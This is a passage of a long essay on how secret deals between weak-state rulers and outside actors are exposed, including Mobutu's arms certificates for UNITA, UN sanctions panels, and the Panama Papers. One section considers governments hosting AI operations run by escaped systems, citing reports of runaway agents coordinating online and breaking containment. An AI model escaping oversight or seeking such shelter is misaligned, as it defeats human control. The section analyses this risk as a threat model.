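# How secret deals between rulers of weak states and outside actors have been exposed, and how soon a deal to host AI would be

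## What these secret deals are and what it means to expose one

In the mid-1990s Mobutu Sese Seko, the president of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), supplied end-user certificates to the Angolan rebel movement UNITA (the National Union for the Total Independence of Angola) in return for diamonds and cash. In an end-user certificate, a government states that the weapons it is buying are for its own forces, and exporting countries commonly ask for one before they let a shipment leave. UNITA had gone back to war after losing Angola's 1992 election, and since September 1993 a United Nations embargo had barred anyone from selling it arms. With a Zairian certificate, a broker could buy weapons for UNITA in Eastern Europe as if they were for Zaire's army.

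The UN Security Council's *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions* (2000) gives the details. Jonas Savimbi, UNITA's leader, confided to Mobutu that he wanted more weapons, and Mobutu agreed to help. Mobutu gave the certificates to Savimbi, who sent them through UNITA's representative in Zaire to an arms broker from Mobutu's own entourage. From 1995, and possibly 1994, until Mobutu lost power in May 1997, planes carrying the weapons landed in Zaire, mostly at night. Handlers put the cargo in bags to make it look like food or clothing. Some of it went into warehouses near the capital, Kinshasa, and the town of Gbadolite, and some was flown straight on to UNITA's airstrips.

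Mobutu's deal was a capture arrangement, meaning a hidden bargain in which a ruler or senior officials give an outside actor the use of state powers in return for money, force or other favours. The outside actor in this case was an armed group, but it can also be a company, a criminal network or a foreign government.

Rulers of weak states, where the treasury is poor and no court or parliament can check the president, have an obvious motive to make such bargains. They also have something to sell, because other governments accept a state's signature however badly its ruler governs. In 1995 and 1996 brokers tried to do without a real signature by presenting forged Zambian certificates to several arms-exporting countries, and the panel believed UNITA was the intended customer. Ukraine stopped the sale. Russia grew suspicious, investigated and cancelled an order for anti-aircraft missiles. Bulgaria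 told the panel that it had cancelled too, though the panel had unconfirmed information that Bulgarian ammunition reached UNITA anyway. A genuine certificate was safer to use because the government that issued it could confirm it if an exporting country called, whereas a forgery might pass only where officials preferred not to check.

Savimbi understood this and lined up a second supplier. In 1993 he sent an officer to tell Togo's president, Gnassingbé Eyadema, that UNITA needed "credible end-user certificates" and that Mobutu might not last. Eyadema accepted, and the officer gave him a passport-sized packet of diamonds. The officer later told the panel that Togo normally received 20 per cent of the arms imported for UNITA, a share Eyadema could take in weapons or in cash.

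Both sides of such a deal may also use a company to hide their involvement. A shell company has no business of its own and exists to hold assets or pass on payments. A company's beneficial owner is the person who really owns or controls it, whoever its papers name. A Human Rights Watch book on the Angolan arms trade, published in November 1994, described a small group of linked companies. A British newspaper had alleged that a network of small firms was airlifting what they called relief supplies into UNITA territory. An invoice named one contractor, and company records showed that it shared offices, directors and shareholders with six other British-registered companies. Records like these can lead an investigator from one name to a group of firms, but they may not reveal the beneficial owner, since a listed shareholder can be another company or a person standing in for someone else. Shared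 offices also don't prove that a firm is a shell.

### Three facts that come out separately

Exposing a capture arrangement requires establishing that an operation exists, who is really behind it, and what the ruler gave and received. Evidence for one is often no evidence for the others, and they can be established years apart.

The existence of an operation is usually the easiest to establish, because people live near it. Human Rights Watch found that UNITA kept small bases inside Zaire, with thirty or so soldiers at a time. Local people said the bases had been there for more than five years, long enough for the soldiers to have standing orders for fish. The flights had witnesses as well. One woman who flew out of UNITA territory in April 1994 described a plane full of empty oil drums, still damp with fuel, whose pilots boasted of making the trip four times a week. (Fuel was under embargo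 too.)

Finding out who is behind an operation is harder because the people running it write its paperwork. In July 1994 Angolan authorities held an Italian ship bound for Zaire with boats and trucks that they suspected were for UNITA; the ship's register listed the customer as a religious congregation. Cargo companies routinely filed false flight plans, according to Human Rights Watch's *Arms Trade and Human Rights Abuses since the Lusaka Protocol* (1996). The purpose of a Zairian end-user certificate was to name Zaire's army as the recipient in place of UNITA.

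The terms of a secret deal leave less evidence than any other part of it. A president and a rebel leader can agree on them in conversation, and a packet of diamonds does not pass through a bank. In its 1994 book, Human Rights Watch called Zaire UNITA's most important source of support, but it could offer little more than a guess about what Zairians got in return: Zairian soldiers who looted the Angolan oil town of Soyo may have been taking repayment for favours their commanders had done for UNITA. By February 1996 the organisation could report that a plane loaded with weapons for UNITA had left Kinshasa's airport for Angola on the afternoon of 7 March 1995. It still wrote that UNITA seemed to get much of its weaponry from private sources, with only "some evidence" that Zaire had provided arms. The exchange of certificates for diamonds and cash became public in March 2000, but the panel's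 description of it gave no figure for either the diamonds or the cash.

On 31 May 1994 Angola's ambassador to the UN gave the Security Council a list of six companies, most of them with aircraft types and registration numbers, and called their flights proof that the Zairian regime was involved. The list was good evidence of the flights, because anyone with access to an airfield could check it, but it could not show what Mobutu had agreed to. A government accused in this way can easily concede the flights and blame private businessmen. In December 1992, when Angola and three other states said South African aircraft were crossing their airspace to help UNITA, South Africa's government denied the charge but allowed that private operators might be doing it. Such a reply is sometimes true, and establishing whether it is takes someone who was party to the deal, or a document from it, rather than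 more photographs of aeroplanes.

### From rumour to consequence

News of a secret deal tends to pass through four stages: rumour, published evidence, official confirmation and consequence.

A rumour is a claim that outsiders cannot check. In 1994, for example, a newspaper reader could not have told which of two claims about weapons reaching UNITA was sound. On 26 May, the marketing director of Armscor, South Africa's state arms agency, told a news conference that he suspected weapons sold to Zaire were going on to UNITA, and he turned out to be right. At about the same time, Zaire's opposition alleged that France was redirecting weapons to UNITA from shipments originally meant for Rwanda, but Human Rights Watch found no credible evidence for that.

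A secret deal is exposed when someone publishes checkable evidence that it exists, such as a named witness, a document or a registration number. Rumour and local knowledge do not count, however accurate they are. The people who sold fish to UNITA's soldiers knew about the bases for years before anyone abroad read about them.

Official confirmation comes when a court, a parliament, a government or an international body adopts the finding as its own. It can be tentative at first. On 15 July 1994, the Security Council announced only that it had evidence of possible violations of the sanctions on UNITA through Zaire and Congo. Full confirmation came almost six years later, on 15 March 2000, when the United Nations (2000) summarised the panel's findings for the press and named Zaire under Mobutu, Togo and Burkina Faso as the most notable providers of certificates and passage for UNITA's arms.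 Zaire's role was already public by then, since a 1999 Inter Press Service article about a Human Rights Watch report had described Zaire as the main gateway for breaking the sanctions until Mobutu fell.

A consequence is anything the parties to a deal suffer because of what was revealed. The panel wanted severe consequences, including a three-year arms embargo on countries whose leaders had deliberately broken the sanctions, followed by three years of probation. On 18 April 2000 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to tighten its measures against UNITA and to consider further ones (United Nations, 2000). It also asked for five experts to monitor violations for six months. These monitors then made a forensic study of end-user certificates and investigated the equipment that had moved from Zaire to Togo. None of this could affect Mobutu, who had been out of power for nearly three years.

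The stages do not have to come in this order. Armscor's representative had only suspicions when he said at that same news conference that his agency would sell Zaire no weapons until it knew where they were going. This consequence came before any evidence about the certificates was published. An arms seller can act on a rumour because it loses only one sale by refusing a customer. The Security Council needs far more evidence to punish a head of state, so it responds later.

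Exposure delay is the time from the start of an arrangement to its exposure. For Mobutu's certificates it was roughly five or six years, from 1994 or 1995 to March 2000. The panel was unsure of the starting year, which it took from testimony given long afterwards. March 2000 is the better end point because the 1994 disclosures covered the traffic through Zaire, and nobody had yet published evidence of a bargain with its president. A reader could reasonably hold that Human Rights Watch had already exposed the deal in November 1994, which would put the delay at under a year. In other cases too, a short delay often runs only to the discovery of the operation, while a long one runs to the discovery of the deal.

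The arrangement ended before its terms became public. In January 1997 Savimbi reportedly became convinced that the United States wanted Mobutu gone, and UNITA began moving its stockpiles out of Zaire. By May the weapons in Kinshasa had gone to Angola, except for some anti-aircraft missiles, which went to Togo along with much of the stock at Gbadolite. Eyadema then became the main source of certificates. Even if investigators had reached Kinshasa that summer knowing all the terms of the deal, they would have found the warehouses empty and UNITA already supplied from elsewhere.

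### The deals nobody has found

Researchers can study only the deals that have been exposed, which creates a selection effect. A list of exposed deals leaves out every deal that is still secret, including any that have been running for thirty years, so the typical delay before exposure on the list is probably too short. Researchers also can't tell from the list alone what share of all deals come to light.

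The exposed deals may be unusual in other ways. Mobutu's dealings involved pilots, cargo handlers, generals, brokers and a rebel army, some of whose officers later changed sides, and his government fell. An agreement between a secure president and one discreet company would leave far fewer people who knew about it and had a reason to reveal it. Recent cases can also make exposure look faster than it is. If a deal that began two years ago is already public, it must have been exposed quickly, and deals from the same year that will take longer to expose are not yet known.

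Investigators' standards of proof also keep some deals out of the record. Before naming a political leader, the panel required direct evidence, confirmed by at least two other sources it considered credible. Its members acknowledged that important participants would "have escaped direct mention" as a result. The panel's case against Burkina Faso stalled when officials refused on the spot to let it inspect an airport that it had reason to think was a transit point for UNITA's arms. The panel judged it highly likely that the authorities had diverted weapons to UNITA, a much weaker finding than it could make about Zaire. A looser standard would have implicated more of the guilty but also some innocent people, and the panel was probably right to reject it. The strict standard does mean that a government's absence from a report of this kind is weak evidence that it made no deal.

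### Why the question arises for AI

An AI operation consists of computers running AI systems, with their power supply, staff and money. It might need a government's protection if the people running it were breaking other countries' laws, or if an AI system outside its developers' control were directing it. A ruler who sold it shelter would be making an AI hosting arrangement, a capture arrangement in which the favour is a safe place to run. The idea became less remote in 2026, when researchers were alarmed by runaway AI agents that reached the internet and, at least once, coordinated with one another there, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a powerful AI beyond human control as a potential new class of threat actor, which defence planning overlooks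 because it assumes human adversaries. The later a hosting arrangement is discovered, the less other governments can do about it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips can run on only a few. He thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might manage a small number of uncooperative states, but that enough untracked hardware inside them could make tracking infeasible. If only a limited group holds copies of a dangerous model, authorities might still stop it spreading, though they would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy. AI systems have already broken into computer networks and out of the ones meant to contain them, but Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, judges that full escape is still hypothetical, though "perhaps nearby". As of December 2026 nobody has published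 evidence of a government sheltering an AI operation of this kind. That is some reassurance, but such a deal could exist without public evidence, just as the terms of Mobutu's deal were still unpublished in 1996.

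## United Nations sanctions panels

The terms of Mobutu's bargain with UNITA became public because the UN Security Council had appointed a sanctions panel of ten people to find out why its embargo was failing. Sanctions panels are small groups of experts who report to the Council on breaches of its sanctions, and they were still fairly new. The Council had set up its first commission of this kind in September 1995 to investigate breaches of the arms embargo on Rwanda, according to Ricart's *Due Process of Law in the Fact-Finding Work* (2008), a legal study of how the panels operate.

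### How a panel is set up and what it can demand

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five of them (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) are permanent and can veto a resolution. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council creates a panel by passing a resolution that sets its questions and deadline. The resolution on UNITA, passed on 7 May 1999, gave its panel six months to establish how UNITA was evading the sanctions, who was helping it, and how to make the sanctions work better.

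Panel members come from different countries and professions. The UNITA panel included nationals of China, Russia, the United States, France and four southern African states. *Report of the Panel of Experts* (Blundell, Callamand and colleagues, 2005) lists the specialities of the five members of a Liberia panel as timber, arms investigation, diamonds, humanitarian conditions and finance. Recruitment can be haphazard. Anders Möllander, a Swedish diplomat, recalls in *UN Angola Sanctions* (2009) that Sweden had put him forward as an ordinary member of the UNITA panel. He heard nothing for a month or two, then was called to Brussels and offered the chair.

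A panel ends when its mandate runs out, typically after six months or a year, unless the Council votes to renew it. Any permanent member can therefore end a panel by vetoing the renewal.

Each panel reports to a sanctions committee made up of diplomats from all fifteen Council members. The committee's chairman forwards the report to the president of the Council and asks for it to be circulated and issued as a UN document. Committees decide by consensus, so any member can hold up a step that needs the committee's agreement. The Council's president, who changes every month, can also cause delay when standing in for a missing committee chairman. In May 2026 China held the presidency and preferred not to circulate a report on the work of the Iran sanctions committee, which it does not recognise. Colombia circulated the report after taking over in June, according to Security Council Report's *A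 Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (2026).

A panel can travel, ask questions and read whatever people choose to show it, but it cannot compel anyone to testify. Ricart quotes a 2002 panel on the plunder of Congo's minerals, which said it worked "without recourse to judicial authority to subpoena testimony or documents". Governments can also fail to answer. Namibia did not reply to the UNITA panel about a list of suspected UNITA officials on its territory. Russia and Belarus had given no substantive answer about their arms sales by the time the panel finished its report. In 2005 Nigeria did not answer the Liberia panel's request to visit and ask about Charles Taylor, the former Liberian president, who was living there in exile.

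Publicity is a panel's main means of pressure. Officials in one country told Möllander that he did not need to see their diamond exchange because its controls were perfect. He replied that he would have to put the refusal in his report, and the panel got in the next day. In Burkina Faso, however, officials refused to open the airport at Bobo-Dioulasso, the foreign minister repeated the refusal several days later, and the panel could only record this.

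### Six months on UNITA's trail

After the embargo of 1993, the Council added travel restrictions in 1997 and a ban on buying UNITA's diamonds in 1998, but for most of this time only a committee of diplomats oversaw the measures. In January 1999 Canada's ambassador to the UN, Robert Fowler, took over the committee and began touring Africa and Europe to press governments and companies. He first asked Washington whether it still supported Savimbi, whom it had backed during the Cold War, and took up the work in earnest once officials told him that it did not.

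Few people expected much from the panel that followed. According to Möllander, the common view was that nobody could trace how the weapons were bought, let alone how the diamonds got out. One UN department head had evidently compared Fowler's mission to Don Quixote's, so Fowler introduced Möllander to him as Sancho Panza.

The panel first met on 26 August 1999 in New York, almost six years after the embargo began. It had $1 million from the UN and pledges of up to $900,000 more from donor governments. Its members split up and visited nearly 30 countries between them, meeting officials, police, diamond traders, cargo companies and journalists. Human Rights Watch (2000), which followed the work closely, estimated that the panel lost up to two months of investigation to poor logistics, largely because it had no central office.

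On 19 October 1999 Angolan government forces captured Andulo, the stronghold where UNITA's arms flights landed. UNITA officers defected or were captured, and in January 2000 Fowler and two panel members flew to Angola and filmed about fifteen hours of interviews in the UN mission's building, with no Angolan officials present. The panel asked for several of the witnesses because of what others had said, and met them at very short notice. The officers said they were speaking freely, but they had a reason to please the government, since its army had taken in all the military defectors at their old ranks.

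These men had taken part in the deals. General Jacinto Bandua had run UNITA's strategic procurement from January 1996. Colonel Alcides Lucas Kangunga, known as Kallias, had carried Savimbi's proposal to Togo and stayed there as UNITA's representative until 1995. A third man had run the control tower at Andulo and knew which aircraft came in and from where.

The defectors' accounts allowed the panel to put precise questions to governments. Bandua, for instance, said that UNITA soldiers had gone abroad for training disguised as Zairians, though they spoke Portuguese and Zairians would have spoken French. Other evidence pointed to Bulgaria. When the panel asked, Bulgaria acknowledged that 40 "Zairian military specialists" had trained on anti-aircraft missiles at one of its air force academies in 1996. It also disclosed issuing 19 permits for arms exports to Togo since the beginning of 1997.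 Neither answer proves that Bulgaria knew whom it was dealing with, but Bulgaria had no interest in supporting the defectors' story.

### What the panel could prove about three presidents

The evidence on Zaire was strong because several witnesses had seen different parts of the same arrangement. On Bandua's first procurement trip to Kinshasa, someone from the president's office met him. The commander of Mobutu's presidential division then showed him a large stock of weapons in a warehouse. More than one source confirmed first-hand that Mobutu was paid.

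Eyadema was still president of Togo when the UN Security Council published similar evidence about him. Bandua testified that he had handed Eyadema packets of diamonds in meetings with Savimbi, after the rest of the delegation had been sent out of the room. The panel also had credible direct evidence that Savimbi had left $5 million in cash with Eyadema to keep it out of reach of the financial sanctions. In October 1998 the two men fell out over money. Savimbi refused to pay what Eyadema asked, and Eyadema would not release a missile system that had arrived for UNITA at the airport in Kara. This dispute is hard to explain if Togo was helping UNITA out of political sympathy alone.

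Burkina Faso's president, Blaise Compaoré, was widely thought to be Savimbi's only real friend among African leaders. The panel found that UNITA sold diamonds to Antwerp dealers in Ouagadougou, the capital, under official protection. Savimbi would telephone Compaoré to say that a delegation was coming. Someone from the president's office met the courier, and guards stayed with the party until it left for Andulo. The panel concluded without qualification that authorities "at the highest levels" had broken the sanctions. Many sources also said that Compaoré received payments, including money for his election campaign and, at least twice, funds to help his government meet urgent obligations. The panel was less certain about the diversion of weapons, where the locked airport mattered, and called it "highly likely".

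The panel used only information that more than one trusted source had confirmed. It had a stricter rule for political leaders, requiring direct evidence backed by two further sources. In practice, this meant testimony from someone who had been present. The panel had first-hand testimony of diamond payments to several African heads of state, and said it had named presidents only where it had such testimony. It knew of allegations against other leaders but declined to repeat them without more corroboration. Some leads arrived too late to check, including the name of an Antwerp diamond company that might have been linked to UNITA's main arms broker. The panel offered its unpublished material to whatever body the Council set up next.

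Some of the gaps had other causes. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the panel never tried to visit the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where Mobutu's warehouses had stood, and took no serial numbers from the captured weapons it inspected. Serial numbers might have allowed the panel to trace the weapons to particular factories and sales without relying on a defector's word. The panel also turned down an analyst offered by Interpol, the international police organisation, and did not have its fifteen hours of interviews fully transcribed.

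Politics may also have shaped the UNITA panel's report. Ricart reports that Alex Vines, who later served on a Liberia panel, alleged that the UNITA panel left out Zambia for fear of giving Angola a pretext to invade. But the published report has a paragraph on Zambia and lists it among the countries whose authorities protected UNITA's representatives, so the panel censored itself only in part, if at all.

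### Luck, reporters and spies

Möllander attributes the panel's success partly to luck, because a government offensive took Andulo midway through the panel's six months. Before that, the people who knew the terms of Savimbi's bargains were still working for him. A panel with the same powers, money and members would probably have learned much less a year earlier.

He also credits openness towards the press. Fowler gave press conferences wherever he went and told Möllander to do the same. At Entebbe airport in Uganda, a journalist asked Möllander what the panel had asked the government and what the government had replied. He answered the first question and suggested putting the second to the government, and someone later raised it in Uganda's parliament. Fowler also used the threat of publicity to press De Beers, the largest diamond company. He told its management that campaigners were preparing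 a boycott of "blood diamonds" and that he would hold the company publicly responsible if the panel caught it trading in them. De Beers stopped buying almost all Angolan diamonds in 1999, and Fowler believes his pressure helped.

Intelligence services gave little help, even where their governments wanted the panel to succeed. Möllander found that they might answer a narrow question, such as who flew in and out of a particular airport, but not an open one, such as what they knew about UNITA. Fowler received some information on condition that he did not pass it to the panel in any form that could reveal the source, so he could use it only to suggest lines of inquiry or to confirm what the panel had learned elsewhere. He told a public meeting in Washington that American intelligence had so far been less useful than sources such as Human Rights Watch. Britain's minister for Africa named sanctions-breakers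 in parliament three times, apparently without warning the committee.

So governments may know about a secret deal for years without exposing it, because publishing what they know can endanger an informant or alert the target that someone is listening.

### What happened to those named

Möllander says that Togo acted after March 2000 to stop being one of UNITA's main havens, but that it is "not obvious" that Burkina Faso did the same. He was assessing the effects of his own work, but his assessment is more credible because he distinguishes between the two countries. Neither president lost power because of the report. Togo was about to take the chair of the Organisation of African Unity when it came out, and Eyadema remained president until he died in 2005. Compaoré remained president of Burkina Faso until an uprising removed him in 2014.

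The traffickers were also hard to stop. The panel named Victor Bout, a Russian whose aircraft had carried goods to UNITA, but he went on delivering arms to conflict zones for another eight years. UNITA, however, was much weaker by the time government soldiers killed Savimbi in 2002, and Möllander attributes part of this to closer monitoring of the sanctions. The monitors who succeeded the panel worked for almost two years and produced several reports, which made it harder for governments to wait for attention to fade.

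### A deal found in eight weeks

A UN panel was already investigating Liberia when the country's government made a secret deal over diamonds. A 2003 peace agreement had set up a transitional government of three former warring factions, and a UN embargo barred the country from exporting rough diamonds. The panel had reported on Liberia in September and December 2004, according to UN Press' *Security Council Renews Liberia Sanctions on Arms, Travel, Timber, Diamonds* (2004).

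On 19 January 2005 ministers signed a 35-page contract with the West Africa Mining Corporation (WAMCO). It gave the company the exclusive right to buy minerals across Liberia west of the St Paul River, except those covered by existing agreements. WAMCO could also set up a private guard force, and annexes included plans to extend its territory to the whole country by the fourth year. The government had not held an open tender or referred the contract to its Monopolies and Contracts Commission.

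The panel disclosed the deal in its interim report, which the United Nations dates to 17 March 2005. It had heard about the deal from several sources and had an unsigned copy of the contract. It described the company as "of unknown provenance and with no mining sector experience", a phrase quoted in Scoop's *'Atmosphere Of Secrecy' Shrouds Liberia Govt Pact*. The minister of mines repeatedly denied that the government had signed anything. By its next report, dated 13 June, the panel had a copy of the contract with his signature and those of several colleagues.

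Blundell and colleagues learned less about who was behind the company. A private investment house, the London International Bank, provided 90 per cent of its backing. WAMCO's general manager held a Liberian diplomatic passport. He and a colleague told the panel that Liberian embassies around the world had invited bids to manage the country's diamonds and gold, and that one ambassador had encouraged their bid in 2004. The panel could not see why people with no background in mining would find the business attractive. It did not report any payment to the ministers, so we know from the contract what the company received, but not what, if anything, the officials got in return. The secrecy and the denials make this look like a capture arrangement, but nobody can be certain without knowing whether the officials benefited.

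Donors quickly responded by suspending the money Liberia needed to meet the conditions for resuming diamond exports. Later in June, the Security Council extended the diamond ban, citing the lack of transparency in the single-company deal, according to UN News' *UN Security Council extends Liberia's diamond and timber export sanctions* (2005).

| Arrangement | Start | Evidence published | Exposure delay |
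|---|---|---|---|
| Mobutu's certificates for UNITA | 1994 or 1995 | March 2000 | Five to six years |
| Eyadema's help for UNITA | Late 1993 | March 2000 | Just over six years |
| Liberia's contract with WAMCO | 19 January 2005 | 17 March 2005 (signed copy reported 13 June) | Eight weeks (just under five months to the signed copy) |

Most of the delay in exposing the UNITA cases came before the panel existed. Once it had met, the panel needed only six months. But starting earlier might not have shortened the delay by much, because the best witnesses did not defect until 1999.

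The Liberian deal was also easier to find. It was a written contract with four signed copies, made by a government of recent enemies, and many donors and peacekeepers in the capital were watching the diamond trade. The UN mission lent the panel aircraft to survey the mines. The deal between Savimbi and Eyadema was an understanding that involved a packet of diamonds and very few people, and an investigator living in Togo in 1994 might have heard nothing about it. The comparison supports having investigators in place before a deal is made, but it does not show that they would find most deals in eight weeks.

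The panel on Liberia also missed things. It heard that people were opening mines under the forest canopy, where it could not see them from the air. It obtained documents and photographs showing that a company had imported mining machinery as farm equipment and declared its value as $33,500, though inspectors put it at nearly $500,000. By then, much of the machinery had disappeared into the interior.

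### Accusation without a hearing

A panel can publicly name someone as an accomplice in a war without hearing that person's side. Ricart objects that being named can have severe consequences, including travel bans, frozen assets and the loss of access to banks, and that people have mostly treated panel findings as if they carried the Security Council's authority. The UNITA panel described its methods in only four paragraphs. Critics also complained that it relied heavily on defectors and that it harshly criticized French-speaking countries while sparing corrupt Angolan officials who had helped UNITA.

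The dispute peaked over Congo. In October 2002 the panel on the country's natural resources named about 160 individuals, companies and states, and recommended travel bans and financial restrictions for some of them. It often published no supporting documents. Uganda accused it of relying on hearsay, and others threatened to sue. In January 2003 the Security Council invited everyone named to respond and told the panel to show them, on request, the evidence linking them to the plunder. The panel held meetings in Nairobi that March, and the UN published 58 replies in June.

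The panel then took some parties off its lists because they had resolved its concerns, for instance by promising to run their businesses more openly, and referred others to national authorities for investigation. It warned that resolving a case did not invalidate its earlier findings. The procedure was fairer than before, but it mixed investigation with negotiation, so readers could no longer tell whether the panel had removed a company because it was innocent or because it had made promises.

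The Congo panel was asking for people's assets to be frozen, so it is hard to accept its defence that it did not aim "to blame or condemn" anyone, only to show how the plunder fed the war. The panels have a better defence in their standard of proof and the right of reply that later panels adopted. The Liberia panel relied on authenticated documents wherever it could, required at least two independent sources otherwise, and put allegations to the accused "where necessary". The monitors who followed the UNITA panel also undertook to give the accused a chance to respond, but Ricart found no responses in their section on the air transport companies.

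Giving accused officials a hearing before publication warns them, and they can then destroy papers or go after witnesses. Publishing their replies afterwards, as the UN did in June 2003, avoids this risk, but an innocent person's reputation may already have been damaged.

Witnesses and investigators face danger. The Congo panel had such trouble protecting its sources that it asked for future panels to have a witness protection programme. In Liberia in 2005, sustained intimidation drove out the representative of a French company hired to check import and export declarations. In March 2017, armed men in Congo's Kasaï region killed Michael Sharp and Zaida Catalán, two members of a later UN expert group on the country, who had gone there to investigate the violence. Experts will tend to avoid places where they could be killed, so their reports will have gaps where the risk was greatest.

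### Vetoes and empty chairs

Panels depend on the permanent members tolerating them, and the members have become less willing to do so. Möllander wrote in 2009 that the rough consensus on sanctions had broken down since about 2004. In 2024 Russia shut down the panel on North Korea by vetoing its renewal. The panel's last report ran to some 600 pages and documented Russia's own breaches of the sanctions, according to *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026), a newsletter article sharply critical of both governments.

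The Iran panel never began investigating. UN sanctions on Iran and the mandate for a panel returned in September 2025, after France, Britain and Germany accused Iran of violating the 2015 nuclear agreement. Russia and China hold that the sanctions had ended permanently. Security Council members must agree on a panel's experts by consensus, and they could not, so the panel had no members for a year, as Nichols reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026). On 17 September 2026 eleven members voted to extend the mandate, two abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the extension. The mandate was due to expire nine days later, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

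The same quarrel left every sanctions committee without a chair. Elected members normally chair the committees, and all fifteen Council members have to approve the list of chairs as a package. For 2026, the United States first objected to Colombia chairing the Haiti committee, and Colombia gave way. Russia and China then refused a list that included the Iran committee, while Western members insisted on including it. Most members accepted Colombia's proposal to settle the Iran chair separately, but Russia and China were unwilling to let the Iran committee meet at all. On 19 August 2026, the ten elected members and the five due to join them said the delay, by then nearly eight months, was the longest of its kind in the Council's history. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) quotes an analyst who saw it as Russian retaliation,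 with China's implicit support, for the return of the Iran sanctions.

In the meantime each month's Council president has done the committees' most urgent work. By July the committees had been unable to hear from their experts between reports, and many of the usual briefings for other UN members had not taken place. Security Council Report found that some Council members apparently preferred this, because they thought that committees working normally would reduce the pressure for a settlement.

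Panels that already had members kept producing reports. Between March and the end of June 2026, Council presidents chaired meetings on the findings of the experts on Libya, Haiti, South Sudan, Yemen, the Central African Republic and Congo, as well as those who monitor Islamic State and al-Qaeda. A ruler in one of these countries who makes a secret deal still risks exposure by UN investigators. In a country without a panel, a ruler with an ally among the Council's five permanent members faces much less risk, because that ally can veto the creation of one.

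## Leaked company and bank records

Journalists can investigate a country that has no sanctions panel, and a Security Council veto cannot stop them. Like a panel, they cannot force anyone to hand over documents, so they depend on people who have the records and decide to share them. Some sources copy a single contract, while others copy enough to make a leaked trove, a large set of internal company, bank or government records passed to journalists without permission.

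The best-known leak is the Panama Papers, 11.5 million files from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that created companies for clients around the world. An anonymous source using the name John Doe offered them to Bastian Obermayer, a reporter at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The newspaper shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a nonprofit network based in Washington. Journalists began publishing their findings on 3 April 2016, after about a year of work.

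### How reporters turn files into a story

The newspaper received the Mossack Fonseca files in instalments. They came to 2.6 terabytes of emails, contracts, passport scans and entries from the firm's client database. Reporters first checked that the files were genuine by comparing samples with court records and other documents from outside the leak.

Next, the files have to be indexed. A scanned contract is only a picture, so software has to turn it into text. A search engine then lists every word with the files that contain it. ICIJ ran this process on dozens of servers at once because a single computer would have taken far too long.

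Once the text is searchable, a program can compare the names in it with lists of presidents, ministers, their relatives and people under sanctions. A match is only a lead, because many people share a name and one person's name may have several spellings. Reporters look for a date of birth, an address or a passport number to confirm that they have the right person. The comparison also misses owners who appear only through a lawyer or cousin who isn't on any list.

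Newsrooms share leaked records partly because a reporter in Accra may recognise a Ghanaian minister's business partner whose name would mean nothing to a reporter in Munich. Nearly 400 journalists in about 80 countries could search the Panama Papers and discuss their finds in a private online forum. The newsrooms agreed to hold their stories until a common date, so none had to rush its checks to beat a competitor.

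Reporters then check what they find against company registers, court records, annual reports and interviews. Archives contain drafts and proposals that were never carried out, so a genuine contract in the files doesn't prove that anyone signed it or paid.

The last step is the right of reply, when reporters send their findings to the people concerned and ask for comment, which gives those people some warning. On 28 March 2016, six days before publication, the Kremlin's spokesman told the press that ICIJ had sent questions and was preparing an attack on President Putin. An official who has been warned can move money or go to court, but he can't destroy records that newsrooms already hold. Reporters with leaked records therefore risk less by offering a hearing before publication than a sanctions panel does while it is still collecting evidence.

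In May 2016 ICIJ published a searchable database of the companies and the people connected to them, but it withheld most of the underlying documents to protect private information. Outsiders can use the database to check that a person held shares in a company, but they usually have to trust newsrooms' accounts of the emails.

The Pandora Papers investigation, published in 2021, drew on 11.9 million files from fourteen offshore service firms. ICIJ used machine learning to find particular forms inside longer documents, but staff still copied out some handwritten ones. By 2026 general-purpose language models could do much of this work without special training. A reporter could ask for every loan agreement involving a state mining company, in any language, and receive translated extracts with references to the original pages.

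Someone still has to open those pages, because a model can misread a figure or attribute a payment to the wrong company. Documents the model has overlooked are harder to notice. Sending leaked files to a commercial AI service can also endanger a source, so a cautious newsroom runs its models on its own machines. AI has also made it easier to forge convincing emails, so comparing leaked files with outside records is more important than it was in 2016.

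Reading leaked files faster has a limited effect on how soon secrets are exposed. Reporters spent about a year on the Panama Papers, but some of the files dated from the 1970s. If AI had cut that year to a month, the public would still have waited decades to learn about the oldest companies, because nearly all of the delay came before the leak.

### What the Panama Papers held on African oil and mining

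ICIJ and more than a dozen African news organisations published a further series on 25 July 2016. Reporters from several countries, including Niger, Togo and Burkina Faso, were working on the files for the first time. They found that businesses in 52 of Africa's 54 countries had used companies created by Mossack Fonseca. According to ICIJ's *New Panama Papers series exposes secret deals in Africa*, businesses in 46 countries had used these companies for oil, gas and mining deals or exports. The Center for Public Integrity's *New Panama Papers series exposes secret deals in Africa* (2016) is almost identical but gives the number of countries as 44.

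The files contained more than 1,400 companies whose names alone suggested oil, gas or mining. Many did legitimate business. ICIJ identified 37 companies with activities in Africa that had already appeared in legal proceedings or drawn criticism from national or international agencies. These figures don't give a rate of wrongdoing, because the 1,400 companies come from the whole trove, not just Africa, and the 37 include only those that had already attracted official attention. The figures also don't measure how many previously unsuspected corrupt deals reporters found.

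Prosecutors already knew about the Algerian case. Italian investigators were looking into nearly $275 million in alleged bribes for energy contracts and had listed 17 offshore companies as belonging to the suspected middleman, Farid Bedjaoui. Mossack Fonseca had set up 12 of them. The leak gave reporters the law firm's own papers on those companies, one of which the investigators had called a crossroads for illicit money. Mossack Fonseca had not set up the other five, so even its complete archive would have shown only part of the network.

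Mossack Fonseca replied that it followed the letter and spirit of the law and had never faced a criminal charge in nearly 40 years. It closed in 2018. In June 2024 a Panamanian court acquitted 28 defendants in a money-laundering trial over the affair. The judge found that investigators had not properly preserved the chain of custody for electronic evidence from the firm's servers. A leaked file that satisfies a careful newspaper can still fail in court, where prosecutors must show who handled it and that nobody altered it.

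### The Congolese mine sales

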